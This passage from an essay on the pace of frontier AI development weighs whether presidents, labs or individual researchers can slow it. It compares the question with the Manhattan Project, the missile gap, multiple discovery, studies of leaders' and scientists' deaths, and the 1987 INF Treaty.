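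The claim that nobody is in a position to stop AI is least convincing for the American government. Its authority ends at the border, but every model that has led Epoch's index in recent years came from a company based in the United States. The government cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and can decide who may buy the chips, so it already has much of the power that the paper says is missing. Gan calculates that the United States could delay the most dangerous stage of development by well over a year without losing its lead. Trump could therefore begin to slow the industry, even if Congress might not let him finish, and the main obstacle is that he doesn't want to.

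The paper also collects 50 older safeguards, from juries to bank supervisors, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the list covers only safeguards that survived and omits those that one party introduced and others ignored. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of review it recommends, so they would benefit if companies took its advice.

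### Those who speed AI up and those who slow it down

People who sped AI up seem to have had more effect than people who tried to slow it down, and some of them later tried to slow it down themselves. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and started xAI in 2023. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab shortens an 18-month takeoff to less than 15 months, while near-total restraint by one of three labs lengthens it to only 20 months. The model is too simple for us to trust the exact numbers, and Anthropic's engineers would probably have built AI somewhere else. Even so, Amodei may well have sped AI up more by creating a strong competitor to OpenAI than he has slowed it by delaying one of Anthropic's models.

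Competition helps to explain this. Someone who starts a company or sells more chips needs investors and customers but not competitors' consent, and those competitors then feel pressure to keep up. Slowing down achieves little unless competitors do the same. American companies would face this asymmetry even without China, and most of the examples here involve competition among them.

Comparing people in similar jobs helps to separate the effect of the race from that of their position. Huang and Amodei were both chief executives seeking something from the same president. Huang wanted licences to sell chips, which the government could grant at once and would make money for his company. He got some of them even though his opponents said the sales would help China win. Amodei wanted companies to slow down and the government to tighten chip controls on China. The government rejected the slowdown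 but tightened the controls two months later, for reasons that predate his essay. Fear of China therefore hindered both men, and Huang did better partly because his request was easier to grant.

This comparison involves only two people, and the record overrepresents those whose efforts had visible results. Some attempts to speed up AI have also failed. In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though its supporters had the industry's money and the argument about China on their side.

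The difference between an employee's influence and a president's comes more from their positions than from competition with China. Coxon could not have slowed frontier AI development much even if China had no AI industry, because Anthropic and its American competitors would have carried on. A president can bind all the American companies at once, so competition among them is a much smaller obstacle for him, and China is the main outside constraint. The strength of that constraint is uncertain, because no president has yet tried to slow frontier development, and nobody knows how Congress, the courts and the companies would respond.

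## Historical comparisons: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and simultaneous invention

Fear of a rival has sped up weapons programmes before. It helped the United States build an atomic bomb in a few years and, two decades later, more than a thousand long-range missiles. In both cases the rival was far less advanced than Americans feared, and the work continued after they found out. Individual scientists have rarely been able to hold back a discovery that others were close to making, but some national leaders have greatly changed events, mostly where few institutions could stop them.

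### The race against a German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Physicists soon realised that each splitting atom might release neutrons that split more atoms, and that this chain reaction could power a bomb. Several of those who warned of the danger in Britain and the United States were refugees from fascism who knew how capable the physicists still in Germany were.

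The American response was slow at first. A committee that President Roosevelt set up in October 1939 began by approving $6,000 for materials. The decisive push came from a British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt approved a larger effort that October, and in 1942 the army took over what became the Manhattan Project. It cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Nobody knew which method of producing the explosive material would work, so the army saved time, at great expense, by building plants for several methods at once. A government with more time could have tried the cheapest method first.

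By then Germany had stopped racing. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of most of the research. German physicists carried on with small reactor experiments. The Americans didn't know this and assumed Germany was still racing to build a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof and got it in April 1945, when the mission seized German uranium and began to capture the scientists.

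The news did not slow the Manhattan Project. American planners discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test in July 1945. By then the plants were running, the war with Japan continued, and some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union.

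Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the project's start better than its continuation. It is hard to say how much that fear sped up the work, because the United States was also fighting a world war and would have wanted a decisive weapon even if Germany had had no physicists. But the United States would almost certainly not have spent so much so quickly in peacetime.

### A Soviet lead that did not exist

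In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence estimated the next year that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. This was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce, and nobody had observed production on that scale. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

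| Date | What American leaders knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | Spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no large deployment | President Eisenhower doubted the gap but kept the evidence secret |
| February 1961 | Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters privately that there was no gap | The White House said it was too early to judge |
| March 1961 | Satellite photographs were still incomplete | Kennedy asked for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles |
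| September 1961 | A new estimate, based on better photographs, gave the Soviet Union 10 to 25 launchers | The administration continued to expand the force, which reached 1,000 Minutemen by 1967 |

Even the September estimate was probably too high, since the Soviet Union seems to have had only about four operational launchers. Kennedy made his first increases while the evidence was uncertain, but his administration made most of its later decisions after its own intelligence had shown that the United States was ahead. According to one later account, McNamara defended about 950 missiles as the fewest he could propose without Congress attacking him. Eisenhower had already started the Minuteman programme, so the United States would have built many of these missiles without the scare.

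Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in American warnings about Chinese AI. They point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The air force fits that description, since it made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and would have operated most of the American ones. But its motives don't explain the whole error, because Khrushchev was also bluffing and Soviet secrecy made the bluff hard to disprove.

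The mistaken belief in a missile gap also helped create a real arms race. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. After that crisis, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles so quickly that by around 1970 it had more of them than the United States. This is the best historical support for the worry that talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence could cause one. However, the missile gap mainly affected how many weapons the two countries built, so it is weaker evidence about how fast technology improves.

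### Szilard, Rotblat and the limits of conscience

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep Germany from learning that an atomic bomb might be possible. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and had assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and asked him not to publish if he found that splitting uranium released neutrons. The following month Szilard and a colleague at Columbia University found those neutrons, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. Both groups sent papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication.

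Joliot-Curie's team had made the same discovery and published it in March. Szilard and his allies asked the French to hold back further results, but the French refused, partly because they doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days, German physicists wrote to two government departments about possible uses of uranium, and officials in Berlin called a meeting on the subject before the end of the month.

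Szilard's plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, and each risked losing the credit if another published first. Three teams made the discovery within weeks of one another, so any one team's silence could have delayed the news only briefly. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American physicists and journal editors organised a voluntary system for withholding papers on fission. By then the war had made the danger obvious, and France had fallen. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one.

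When secrecy failed, Szilard tried to speed up the American work. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The letter led to the committee and its $6,000, which supported early work on reactors. But the British report that changed American policy in 1941 grew out of calculations by two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose work did not depend on the letter. Without Szilard, the American programme probably would still have started, though perhaps some months later.

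Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and in December he left Los Alamos. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. His departure had no visible effect on the work, and the first test followed seven months later. Security officials made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could hardly persuade anyone to join him. Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he left Anthropic in 2026, which gave him a chance to persuade others. Rotblat had more influence later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

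### How replaceable inventors are

Three teams finding the same neutrons is an example of what sociologists call multiple discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), these examples date from 1420 to 1901 and include five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once its components exist, so once there are railways and electric motors, someone will soon combine them.

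(Roughly) Daily (2025) retells the writer Brian Potter's account of the telephone, in which Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in February 1876. The world would still have had the telephone if Bell had given up that morning.

The list shows that multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looks for studies that count both single and multiple discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers register their results before publication, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one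 independent discoverer. The rate for American patents was far lower, about 0.02%.

These rates imply that many discoveries would have taken a long time for anyone else to make. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate may be realistic for ideas whose importance is clear in advance, because they attract many more researchers. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to be lost.

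An individual can affect when an idea is discovered, even if others would eventually have found it. If others have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they will take ten years on average, which is a very long delay in AI. But the leading AI companies have thousands of engineers using similar methods to work on problems that everyone in the industry considers important. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed that its first reasoning models worked. OpenAI had already shown that the approach was promising, so R1 was not an independent discovery, but it suggests that an individual who withholds an obvious next step would delay it by months at most. An individual with an idea that nobody else takes seriously might make more difference.

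### What happens when a leader dies

Political leaders are harder to study than inventors because countries often replace them when things go badly. If economic growth improves after an election, the new leader may deserve the credit, or the old one may have lost because of a recession that was about to end anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. The data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, including 57 such deaths that the study could use. For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after.

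In the countries studied, annual growth rates typically varied by about 6 percentage points, so chance alone would make two five-year averages differ by a typical 3.8 points. That corresponds to a variance of 3.8², or 14.4. After a leader's death, the variance of the difference was 31% greater than chance would explain, an excess of about 4.5. The difference reflects two leaders, the one who died and the successor, so each accounts for half the excess, or 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. By this estimate, a leader who is better than average by a typical amount (one standard deviation) raises growth by 1.5 points a year.

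As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found no unusual changes in growth. The effect came from autocracies, where a typical difference between leaders changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature, and it disappeared in those with parties. The result is therefore hard to apply to present-day China, where Xi Jinping has great power but rules through a party.

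Even if leaders matter, it is hard to tell which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of 650 leaders to economic growth and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. Growth varies so much for other reasons that a leader's average record is a worse guide to their contribution than assuming all leaders are equally good. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among the 45, because growth in autocracies is also more erratic. The same caution applies to crediting or blaming a president for a few good months on an AI index.

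The results for democracies may not apply to an American president's influence on the pace of AI, because national growth depends on millions of decisions, while frontier AI depends on a few companies and a scarce supply of chips. Presidents also face fewer checks on export controls and other national security measures than on most economic policy. If leaders matter most where others can't stop them, a president's personal views should count in these areas. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that their sample could easily have missed an effect.

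### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used deaths in a similar way to study scientists. They found that after 112 leading academics died unexpectedly, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5–8%. A star evidently contributes something to other people's work that they can't easily replace.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, with similar fields whose stars survived. After a death, papers by newcomers rose by 8.6% and papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, according to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*. PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time?* puts the fall at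 about 40%, but both articles report a rise for newcomers and a fall for co-authors.

The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be widely cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in person. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. A leading researcher can therefore keep a field on one approach, and losing that researcher may change the field's direction more than its speed.

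Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying these results to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams. Frontier AI is much closer to big science than to the small laboratories they studied. An outsider with a better idea can't simply enter the field when a star leaves, because testing the idea at full scale may take a data centre. Colleagues with access to the same chips can also continue a departing researcher's work, just as Rotblat's colleagues continued his at Los Alamos.

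### The missile treaty of 1987

Rivals have sometimes agreed to stop building a type of weapon. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

The ban was easier to check than a limit would have been, because even one banned missile was a violation. Each country declared its missiles, let the other's inspectors count them and watch their destruction, and at first accepted up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. Because the Soviet Union was still allowed to make a longer-range missile that resembled a banned one, American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant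 in Utah.

Both countries also had something to trade. The Soviet Union had been deploying new missiles aimed at western Europe since the 1970s, and the United States deployed its own there from 1983. Both could give these up without risking defeat because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. But these conditions were not enough. Reagan had proposed banning the main missiles in 1981, and the Soviet leadership refused. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 after Konstantin Chernenko died in office. He accepted far more intrusive inspections than earlier Soviet leaders had, and in 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal also limit Reagan's missile defence programme. One case can't prove that another Soviet leader would have refused, but it fits the finding that individuals matter most in autocracies.

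Gan notes that successful agreements on nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases all relied on terms the parties could check. He also cites research on why arms control is rare, which finds that the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure missiles without learning much else, but an inspector checking what an AI company was training might learn methods worth billions of dollars. The chip counts in Gan's modelled agreement would therefore be easier to accept than inspections of training.

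The missile treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. An agreement between two AI powers could face the same problem if a third power caught up.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments paid for the bomb and the missiles and could have cancelled them. Private companies build frontier AI and would keep building it if Washington lost interest in beating China. They also have customers whose demand for a better coding model doesn't depend on what China is doing, whereas a government that no longer feared its enemy would have little reason to buy more warheads. Comparisons with the Cold War are therefore likely to make national rivalry look more important to the pace of AI than it is.

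A country that pulls ahead in AI can also expect to keep its lead for a shorter time than the United States kept its nuclear monopoly. Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets didn't test a close copy until August 1949 because they first had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model as soon as they have enough chips, and distillation doesn't require theft at all. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since a thief still needs large numbers of them to train a better model.

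The missile gap ended when satellites photographed the launch sites, but photographs could not settle a dispute about AI in the same way. A satellite can show that China has built a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues describe existing tests of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, but they also see much less secrecy today than during the nuclear arms race. Anyone can download and test the leading Chinese open-weight models, so a false claim about them would not last long, whereas one about a secret Chinese project could last for years, as the belief in a German bomb did.
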